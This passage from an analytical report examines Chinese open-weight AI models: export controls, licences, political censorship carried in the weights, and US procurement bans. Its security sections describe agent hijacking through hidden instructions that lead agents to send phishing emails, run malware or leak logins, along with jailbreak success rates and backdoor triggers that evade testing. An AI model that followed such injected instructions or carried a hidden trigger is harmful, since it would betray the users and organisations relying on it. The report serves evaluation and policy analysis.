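If Beijing stopped open releases, it would lose the customers who insist on running the models themselves. The Takshashila analysts add that good free models limit what American developers can charge, leaving them less money for research. A ban would ease that pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why it might close them

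Security is the most obvious reason to close models. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. A Chinese model of similar ability would be just as useful to other governments or criminals, and nobody could recall the weights once they were published. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that the risk was small for now because few people had enough computing power to threaten China with its largest models, and the United States, which had enough, already had better models. That argument gets weaker as Chinese models catch up with American ones or need less computing power to run.

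Chinese companies also have less commercial reason to publish their weights as they catch up. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, Yang said that publishing a leading model would "very likely be irrational" and that open release was more a tactic for companies that were behind. Moonshot was behind the American leaders when it later published Kimi K2, which is consistent with what he said. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company that took the lead would have a reason to keep its weights private.

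The Chinese government has already intervened in private AI companies to keep technology in China. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. In June the authorities tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese technology or data. Reuters' sources said the authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export laws.

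These measures are good evidence that Beijing could enforce a ban on open releases, but weaker evidence that it wants one. They restrict the movement of people, companies and know-how. Foreign developers can learn much less from published weights than from an experienced engineer, because the weights don't come with the training data or a record of failed experiments. Beijing can therefore keep engineers in China and still allow their models to be released openly.

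The Takshashila analysts predict that China will begin imposing restrictions in stages around late 2028, perhaps by delaying international releases or limiting access to the most capable models. They expect this to happen after the Chinese industry consolidates, foreign users become dependent, or models become so cheap that giving them away brings little further advantage. The October draft came about two years before that date, but with automatic licences it need not delay a release by much.

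### When developers close models themselves

A developer can stop publishing weights without any order from Beijing. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen3-Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish the models in full, while management cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang write that this disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer.

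Alibaba's management has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed. If Alibaba published it, any cloud company could offer it without having paid for the training. Smaller open models still attract developers, some of whom will rent Alibaba's computers or later pay for the closed model. But if Alibaba's open models fell too far behind those of DeepSeek or Moonshot, developers could switch, and Alibaba would lose those potential customers.

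Competition has also pushed developers toward open release. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing how much attention DeepSeek-R1 attracted. Alibaba still releases open models too, including Qwen3.6, which AI Singapore built on in May 2026. If other developers copied Alibaba, adopters would keep getting open mid-sized models but could use the best ones only through an API. This would affect Anysphere a great deal, though it would make little difference to the housing office.

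### Licences for large users

Developers can also publish the weights but limit what large companies may do with them. The developers' licences became more permissive in early 2025, but some have since become stricter.

| Model | Release | Licence | Special terms for large users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Alibaba's own | Permission from Alibaba above 100 million monthly users |
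| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | None |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Visible credit above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |

Alibaba's 2024 rule applied to the largest Qwen2.5 model. Alibaba released most of the smaller ones under Apache 2.0, but limited the 3-billion-parameter version to non-commercial use. Three months after DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, Alibaba dropped these limits for all the Qwen3 models it published.

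Moonshot's rule for K2 is much less demanding than Alibaba's for Qwen2.5-72B, though it could still be awkward for a company that would rather not advertise its use of a Chinese model. Moonshot wrote a separate licence for K3 in July 2026, and some other recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

A negotiated agreement gives the developer more power than a rule requiring users to credit it, because the developer can refuse or set a price. It also gives the Chinese government a way to intervene, because a company that needs an agreement has to deal directly with a business subject to Chinese export rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered for this kind of overseas licensing as well as for open releases.

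Moonshot also released K3 before publishing its weights. The model came out on 16 July and the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, so for 11 days nobody outside Moonshot could run their own copy. A developer that waited longer could sell access to its newest model for months and still publish the weights eventually.

### What a restriction could reach

The Chinese government has authority over the developer, but not over every computer that holds a copy of the weights.

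| Item | Could a Chinese restriction stop it? | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Copy on an adopter's own server | No | Outside the controls if already public |
| Published model on an independent foreign host | Generally no | Outside the controls |
| Open release of a new restricted model | Yes | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model installed abroad under a private contract | Yes | Licence required, sometimes automatic |
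| Developer's own API | Yes | Outside the controls |

If Alibaba deleted Qwen from its Hugging Face page, new users could still get the model from the many people who have republished it in compressed form, as the Apache licence allows. Beijing could pressure a foreign cloud company that did business in China, but it would have to pressure every other host too to make the model unavailable.

Beijing could stop improvements to those copies much more easily. A ban on new releases would also cover corrected versions of old models, and it might end help from the developer's engineers. The commerce ministry spokesperson said that whether something is an export depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. By that test, support like Alibaba's for AI Singapore could need a licence if it involved a restricted model.

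If Beijing stopped open releases but left APIs alone, companies running their own copies would be worse off than DeepSeek's API customers, who would keep getting new models.

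## Do censorship and security weaknesses come with the weights?

Political bias and weak safeguards come largely with the weights of a Chinese model. The risk that users' questions reach China comes from the computers that run the model, so an adopter can avoid it by using different computers. A deliberate backdoor would also be in the weights. The Stanford brief reported no known verified case in December 2025, and a September 2026 advisory from three American security agencies was about Chinese developers copying American models rather than backdoors.

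| Concern | Where it lies | Does running the weights locally remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | The weights, plus filters in the developer's app | Only the filters |
| Data reaching China | The developer's or host's servers | Yes |
| Weak resistance to misuse | The weights, plus any filters on the developer's servers | No, and the adopter loses those filters |
| Hidden behaviour | The weights | No |

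### Political content in downloaded models

Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Chinese content rules affect developers' work from cleaning training data to fine-tuning. If a tenant asks DeepSeek's official app about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, a filter on DeepSeek's servers may interrupt or overwrite the answer, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). DeepSeek also trained the model itself to avoid certain answers. The effects of that training remain if the housing office runs its own copy of R1, even though the copy doesn't include the filter.

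Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that R1 censors its answers even when it runs privately. They drew up 96 sensitive categories using 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered matching questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, asked R1 the rest, and kept about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored.

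R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the censored cases it skipped the reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. Stock answers made up 97.3% of the collection, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of it. The researchers kept only the questions R1 censored, so the collection can't show how often it censors.

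In their first filtering step, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of an older collection of 1,156 questions about China, because many asked for something harmful. A refusal on a Chinese topic is therefore not always political.

The bias is much stronger in Chinese. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models. They found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's, and factual errors in 34% of DeepSeek's. GLM's answers, by contrast, were factually accurate. The study included a downloadable model, Qwen3-8B, but found that sensitivity specific to the Communist Party was concentrated in Chinese models used through an API. Downloaded models may therefore be less biased than these percentages suggest.

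Chinese models also evade questions more often in Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares responses to the same request when its political subject changes. Deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The models could often classify requests they wouldn't help with, so they weren't simply failing to understand them.

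There is less evidence for other languages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on political topics in four languages in November 2025. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI doesn't specify in its summary whether it ran downloaded weights for this test.

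These results are reassuring for a company that serves customers in Spanish, but they may not hold for Vietnamese or Filipino. Users in Vietnam and the Philippines are much more likely to ask about territorial disputes with China, and the training text in their languages may cover those disputes differently. The bias would seldom matter for the housing office, because tenants mostly ask about rent and repairs.

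### Further training can remove the bias or spread it

Developers have reduced the censorship in R1 by fine-tuning it on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid. Others have edited the weights most closely associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that such versions largely keep their other abilities, and describes the censorship as a "partly editable component" of what the model has learned. Naseh and colleagues got past the censorship in about 98% of their samples. Meinhardt and colleagues say that many business users aren't put off by possible censorship.

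Those developers deliberately trained against the bias. If the housing office fine-tunes a model on its old letters, it gives the model no new examples of how to discuss Taiwan, so the original answers will probably remain.

Training on a Chinese model's answers can also carry the bias into a model from another country. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of answers, with DeepSeek-R1 supplying 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each set and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplying the rest. The larger R1's share, the further the resulting model departed from the comparison models on sensitive topics. The researchers could detect a difference after a single pass through the data.

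An American base model may therefore still have Chinese political bias if somebody has trained it on a Chinese model's answers. DeepSeek trained Llama models on R1's answers to make small versions of R1. The effect probably depends on the examples. The experimenters chose a teacher model that was strongly evasive about China, whereas a developer who uses Qwen only to generate arithmetic exercises has much less reason to expect a political effect.

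### Where the questions go

A file of weights can't send anything to China by itself. The software that runs the model handles any communication, and an adopter using its own server can choose that software and block its outside connections.

When people use a Chinese developer's app or API, their questions reach the developer. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the Chinese government or competing companies could then gain access to them, legally or otherwise. Airbnb avoids this risk by using an American provider, but customers on Huawei's standard cloud contract do not.

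Local hosting doesn't prevent every leak. If the office's model can read email and send messages, an outsider might trick it into sending a tenant's details to the wrong person. The risk depends on how well the model resists manipulation and what the office allows it to do.

### What "12 times" measured

CAISI's best-known figure about Chinese models concerns this kind of manipulation, which it calls agent hijacking. CAISI explains that an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task.

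In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

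CAISI separately tested jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get around a model's safeguards. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Stanford brief mistakenly describes the figure of 12 times as a measure of jailbreaking, which is an easy mistake to make because 94 is also about 12 times 8.

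The distinction matters to an adopter because a hijacked agent harms the organisation that uses it, while a jailbroken model mainly helps a user who wants to harm somebody else. The ratio also doesn't show how often hijacking succeeded, since a rise from 1% to 12% and one from 5% to 60% would both be twelvefold.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the results when he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to seek independent confirmation of the results, although CAISI's later tests were more favourable to one Chinese model.

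### Newer models

By July 2026 the figure of 12 times no longer described the best Chinese open models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as an adopter would. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, choosing the most effective for each situation, and none succeeded.

They then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models they tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

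GLM-5.2's other safeguards were mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

The non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 more harshly. The model refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests whose bad purpose is obvious.

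CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' additional filters switched on and GLM-5.2 with no such filter, so it compared complete services with a bare model. This is still the relevant comparison for adopters, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the bare model and has to add any filter separately.

Weak safeguards are more serious in the newest models because those models are more capable. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of how far a model gets in building an attack from a known flaw, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work.

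In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model could build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, they got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they have an interest in the comparison. But CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, and the House Committee on Homeland Security estimates that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

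Refusing to adopt a Chinese model does not protect an organisation from criminals who use one. The committee cites breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same model abilities to find and fix flaws first.

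An adopter is more directly exposed when outsiders can use its model. If the housing office puts a model without added safeguards on its website, anyone can ask it for dangerous instructions, and the office will have to explain the answer. Airbnb's use of a model to summarize support cases is less open to that kind of misuse, though a customer's message could still contain instructions meant to manipulate the model.

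### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave badly only when a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was "no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors" in advanced AI systems. They expected suspicion to continue because of past cases involving Chinese technology, including equipment from the camera maker Hikvision.

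The most specific accusation since then came in May 2026 from the consultancy Booz Allen, which reported that Chinese models wrote weaker code when the user appeared to be American, according to Fox News. Booz Allen said these were not simple backdoors. If the finding holds up, it matters a great deal to anyone who programs with these models, because weak code is easier to attack. It would not by itself prove sabotage, since a model can pick up such an association from its training data without anyone intending it. To tell sabotage from accident, researchers would need to repeat the test with many kinds of users and, ideally, examine how the developer trained the model.

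On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese AI companies. The title in the NSA announcement shows that the advisory was about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on huge numbers of answers from American models. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

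That is a serious accusation about how the companies made their models, but it is not a finding that the models contain backdoors. An adopter might reasonably treat it as a legal or political risk, but it gives no particular reason to expect a downloaded copy of Qwen to behave in ways that harm its owner.

The House committees cited the advisory in their November report and warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true of any model, because a test covers only the questions its designers thought to include.

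Suppose a fault appears at random in a share *p* of all questions, and the housing office tries *n* questions. Then:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 10,000 test questions, the office would almost certainly catch a fault that appears once in every 1,000 questions, but it would have a 99% chance of missing one that appears once in a million.

A deliberate trigger is harder still to find, because its author can choose something that testers are unlikely to try. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can receive about 5 × 10²⁰ four-token sequences, and trying a million per second would take about 16 million years. A trigger could also be a date or a combination of circumstances instead of a phrase.

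Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because a model's behaviour emerges from billions of numbers that can't be read for suspicious instructions the way source code can. Researchers can test particular suspicions, as Booz Allen did by varying the user's apparent nationality. A clean result makes only the tested suspicion less likely.

The same limits apply to American models. Customers of a closed model are in some ways worse off, because they can't examine the weights or distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effects of the developer's filters. They may trust an American developer more, or find it easier to sue, but those are judgments about the company and its government rather than the model.

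An adopter can still limit the damage a hidden fault could do. The housing office's chatbot needs no access to the payment system, and a model that only drafts letters for a clerk to check can do less harm than one that sends them. Companies can have people and other software review all the code the model writes.

### What AI Singapore passes on to its users

A hidden fault or political bias in a base model could survive in a derivative with a new name. Users of Cursor's Composer 2, for instance, would have had no reason to look for tests of Kimi before they knew that Composer 2 was built on it.

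AI Singapore warns that its May 2026 model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to users. According to the model card, nobody tested how well the model resists prompts designed to manipulate it. The model may still refuse some requests because Alibaba's safety training may partly survive in it, but AI Singapore neither added to that training nor measured how much of it was left.

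The tests listed on the card don't resolve the other concerns either. One task checks whether the model can detect toxic language, not whether it refuses to produce any. None covers topics that are sensitive in China. The model learned from a larger Qwen model's output, so the Llama experiment gives some reason to test for inherited evasiveness, though AI Singapore's regional examples may have contained little that would pass it on.

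AI Singapore offers a separate filter, SEA-Guard, developed with researchers from Google and the Thai institute VISTEC. It checks for harmful text in questions before they reach the main model, or in answers before they reach the user. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEA-Guard* that most existing filters rely on English examples or machine translations and miss locally offensive content. For example, one leading filter let through a request that assumed all Indonesians were Muslim.

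The team used language models to write training examples about 53 subjects, including food, festivals and politics. After removing duplicates and poor examples, it had 870,000 for each language. To label an example, a model judged it ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the team averaged the scores. If five judgments were 0.5, three were 0.75 and two were 1, the average would be

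(5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.675.

Anything above 0.66 counted as harmful, and anything from 0.33 to 0.66 as sensitive. Thirty-two native speakers then checked 100 examples each. They rated 79.5% as high quality and 8.2% as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese.

The SEA-Guard filters with 4 and 8 billion parameters build on Qwen-based SEA-LION models, and the one with 12 billion builds on Google's Gemma 3. The team chose not to start from existing filters such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard because their safety policies were opaque and could introduce unknown biases. The same concern applies to some degree to the Qwen models under the two smaller filters, so an adopter that wants a filter independent of Alibaba could choose the Gemma version.

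On a test of Southeast Asian cultural safety, the Gemma version scored 79.5 for questions and 75.2 for answers, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for Google's ShieldGemma. The scores combine how many harmful texts a filter catches with how often its warnings are right, so 79.5 doesn't mean the filter blocks 79.5% of harmful questions. The Gemma version's results differed by less than one point between languages, which supports the claim of uniform protection reported by GovInsider.

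Tasawong and colleagues also report that SEA-Guard withstands adversarial attacks. But some researchers built both the filter and the cultural test, and outside testers might choose harder examples. The filter protects only those who install it, because the main model runs without it.

A Singaporean housing office that used both might block an insulting question about a religious festival before it reached the chatbot. The benchmarks for SEA-Guard cover harmful text and images, so they don't show whether the filter would catch a one-sided answer about Taiwan or a deliberate weakness in code.

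## How are other governments limiting or redirecting this adoption?

American law bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models, including downloaded copies, and bars its contractors from using them for Pentagon work. The wider bans on Chinese models that Washington discussed in 2026 were only bills, draft rules or recommendations. Such rules would not directly bind a foreign company that does no business with the American government, but American chip controls and pressure on American companies that host the models could still affect it.

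### What the Pentagon ban covers

Congress passed the ban in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The ban covers any AI developed by DeepSeek, by its parent High-Flyer, or by a company that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

The act names the developer rather than the app, so it applies however the model is run. For example, a contractor that summarises aircraft maintenance reports for the Pentagon may not send them to DeepSeek's API or process them with R1 on its own server, even one with no internet connection. It may still use R1 for its own payroll, because the ban covers only work on the Pentagon contract. The act's mandatory ban also does not stop it from using Qwen for the maintenance reports.

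That could change without a new law. The act told the defence secretary to consider excluding AI made by a much larger group of companies, including any based in China, if the secretary finds that it poses a risk to national security. Contractors would then have to stop using that AI on Pentagon work too. The statute treats this larger group as a separate category, whose AI is banned only if the secretary decides to exclude it, although *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the group as part of the definition of banned AI.

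The secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, counterterrorism and essential missions. Without the testing waiver, the Pentagon could hardly study R1's weaknesses.

The act is less clear about derivatives. It covers DeepSeek's small versions of Llama, because DeepSeek developed them, but it is harder to tell whether it covers a model that an American company made by fine-tuning R1. The act also bans "successor" AI from DeepSeek, and Freshfields warns that the word could be read broadly. Contractors will probably have to certify that they comply, and a false certificate could expose them to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. Many would probably avoid a derivative that might be covered rather than test the definition in court.

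### Bills, drafts and recommendations

| Measure | Who it would bind | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | The Pentagon, and contractors on Pentagon work | DeepSeek's app, API and weights | Law |
| Bill against DeepSeek in executive agencies | Executive agencies | DeepSeek's app and services | Bill |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Any AI on a government list | Introduced June 2025 |
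| General Services Administration contract clause | Its contractors | All foreign AI, in the first draft | Draft of March 2026, revised in June |
| House report's proposed bar | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Models developed in China | Recommendation of November 2026 |

Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer. As worded, it arguably would not stop an agency from running R1's weights on its own server.

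The *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give a federal procurement council 60 days to list all AI developed by foreign adversaries. The list would be public, so buyers outside government might also treat it as a warning. Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* classifies the House version as still under deliberation.

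The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, went furthest in its March draft clause. The draft, quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, banned foreign AI systems, including any component developed or controlled by a non-American entity. That would have excluded France's Mistral and Switzerland's Apertus as well as Qwen. Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that companies objected to the ban, among other parts of the draft, because it covered even open-source data and research. The agency published a revised clause on 17 June.

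The House report of 20 November has 12 recommendations. Smalley lists the main ones: an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for documenting where models come from, an "AI bill of materials", systematic testing of Chinese models, and a bar on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A committee report has no legal force, so each would need a law, a regulation or an agency decision.

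A bill of materials lists a product's components. The one for Cursor's Composer 2 would have to include Kimi, and a company that built Composer 2 into its own product would pass that entry on to its customers. This would help a hospital find the models inside products it had bought from contractors, but only if every company in the chain reported honestly. The hospital still couldn't tell from the list whether a model was safe.

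The proposed bar would affect the three companies in the House investigation differently. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to summarise guests' complaints, and DoorDash could keep using Kimi to check its code, as long as neither did so for a federal contract. Anysphere could lose customers if "developed in China" includes American derivatives of Chinese models, such as its Composer 2, because software contractors might then have to stop using Composer 2 on government work.

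Congress was also considering milder measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The Commerce Department can also use the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send to the companies named on it. In June 2026, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to obtain American technology, but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from running its models. Z.ai is already on the list, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its business.

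### Could Washington ban the weights themselves?

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted American officials to consider much broader restrictions. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, lists the ideas they raised. The president could declare a national emergency and restrict transactions involving Chinese models. Agencies could require companies to disclose their use of the models, or send warning letters through financial regulators. Another proposal, which the article calls "puzzling", was to apply export controls to what American companies bring in from abroad.

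Officials justified these ideas partly by accusing Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whose download counts appear above, thought that, given the dates, Fable's outputs probably weren't used to train K3. If he is right, the accusation was a weak basis for restricting K3, though that wouldn't settle the accusations about other Chinese models.

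A ban on published weights would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts have treated computer code as speech, which the First Amendment protects, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A court might give weights less protection than source code, because nobody writes them line by line or can read them for meaning. Government purchasing rules are much safer legally, because an agency that declines to use Qwen doesn't stop anyone else from publishing it.

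The Commerce Department itself exempted open-weight models when it drew up an earlier export rule for model weights, because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks. It also exempted derivatives whose extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the original training, whichever was higher. By the estimate used above, AI Singapore's continued pre-training of Qwen3-32B took 1.9 × 10²² operations, about one five-hundredth of the first limit. A rule meant to cover derivatives like this one would have to apply to far smaller projects than the earlier rule did.

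Finding the derivatives would be difficult too. A regulator could search for exact copies of the original file by its fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and compressing the model changes nearly the whole file. An expert who had both sets of weights could often tell that one came from the other, because light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. But a customer who uses a product over the internet sees only its answers, not the weights needed for this comparison.

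Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* questions whether the government could enforce a ban. The government couldn't delete existing copies, but it could still change what large companies do. Airbnb, which has lawyers and auditors and runs Qwen on a provider's computers in the United States, would almost certainly comply, and so would the provider. A hobbyist with a copy on a laptop might not, and a criminal would have no reason to. A ban would therefore do much more to reduce commercial dependence on Chinese models than to keep hackers from using them.

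Foreign adopters could also be affected. AI Singapore publishes its Qwen-based models on Hugging Face, an American company that might have to remove them. New users could probably still find the files on a site outside the United States, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. An adopter that runs its model on an American cloud service might have to move it to another host.

British politicians have raised a related concern about all open-weight models. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among the gaps in British regulation. Such safeguards would apply before a model is published, which is the only time a government can be sure of controlling the file, and for Chinese models it is the Chinese government that has this opportunity.

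### Rules on the chips

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, effective immediately. Chinese companies can't buy the best of these chips but had been renting time on them in other countries. Tang reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need additional licences because the department considers the risk of diversion higher there.

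The aim is to make it harder for Chinese developers to train their best models. If this works, adopters everywhere may get new open models later, or get weaker ones. The licensing rules could also affect adopters directly. A company in Jakarta that wants its own Nvidia chips may have to wait longer for them, whether it plans to run Qwen or Google's Gemma. Huawei, which already sells its token service in Indonesia, could benefit from the delay.

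Huawei's Ascend chips carry a different legal risk. The US government warned in May 2025 that using them could break American export rules, about a week before the Malaysian project was announced and withdrawn. A company that installs the chips in its own data centre is the most clearly exposed, because it operates the hardware itself. The Johannesburg insurer, which only sends text to Huawei and gets a summary back, doesn't own or control any chips, so its legal position is less clear. But its service would suffer if Huawei's local partners became unwilling to work with Ascend. A bank with American business would have more reason than a small shop to ask a lawyer before signing the contract. Running DeepSeek's weights on another company's chips avoids this risk.

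### The rival coalitions

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, at an annual conference in July 2026. President Xi Jinping attended for the first time and promised support for open-source models and for AI as an "international public good". Lim and Wen (2026) write in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that many analysts see the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition for securing supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals.

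The two have rather different purposes. Pax Silica could help members obtain the chips that any model needs, but having chips doesn't determine which model they should run. The Chinese organisation bears more directly on that choice, since Beijing links it to open releases, but a country can download Qwen without joining. Membership would be more useful if it brought engineers, computing power or a promise of future weights. China's October draft on technology exports offers members extra support with importing Chinese technology, which could come to include such help.

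Xi's pledge is a political commitment, and the ministries that drafted the export rules could still refuse a licence. Adopters that want a secure supply would do better to keep a copy of the weights and a second base model, as AI Singapore does, than to rely on either coalition.

Lim and Wen describe a contest over whose technology the world will run on and who gains leverage over the countries that depend on it. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on national security law, also thinks the most important question is whose models everyone else builds on, but expects no country to win outright because adopters are deliberately hedging. Singapore's use of American, Chinese and Swiss base models for version 4 of SEA-LION fits that prediction.

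### The case for restriction

Those who favour tighter rules often compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Lawfare reports that seven senators made this comparison when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise the models. It is a good argument for acting early, even though models are easier to replace than telecoms equipment.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) that Chinese models are a growing threat but that banning them would not serve American interests. As an example of their weak safeguards, it cites government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. CNAS wants Washington to test the models and "go on offense" against their developers, whom it accuses of smuggling American-designed chips, using foreign data centres to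 get around export controls and distilling American models. Under such a policy, adopters could keep their current models but might wait longer for new ones.

In an earlier report, CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. These assessments would also help foreign buyers, since few housing offices can test a model themselves. But three days is very little time to look for hidden behaviour, so an early assessment would mostly cover known attacks and obvious weaknesses.

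Tests could also become requirements without a legal ban. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can issue guidelines but can't make them binding. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the full version of the CNAS article, gives the example of guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which was once voluntary and is now a condition of defence contracts. Cloud companies and large buyers might adopt a standard for models first, and government contracts could require it later.

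The article predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing the standard. That seems right for safeguards against misuse, but GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks. The result would depend on whether the standard measured danger to the user, to other people, or both.

The other Just Security article supports testing all sufficiently capable models, American and Chinese, and admitting those that pass. It notes that China already requires developers to pass a review of their models' content before offering them to the Chinese public. Testing every model by the same rules would make it harder to use safety as a pretext for protecting American companies. It would also be expensive for small developers, unless the rules applied only to models above a certain level of ability.

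### What adopters could lose

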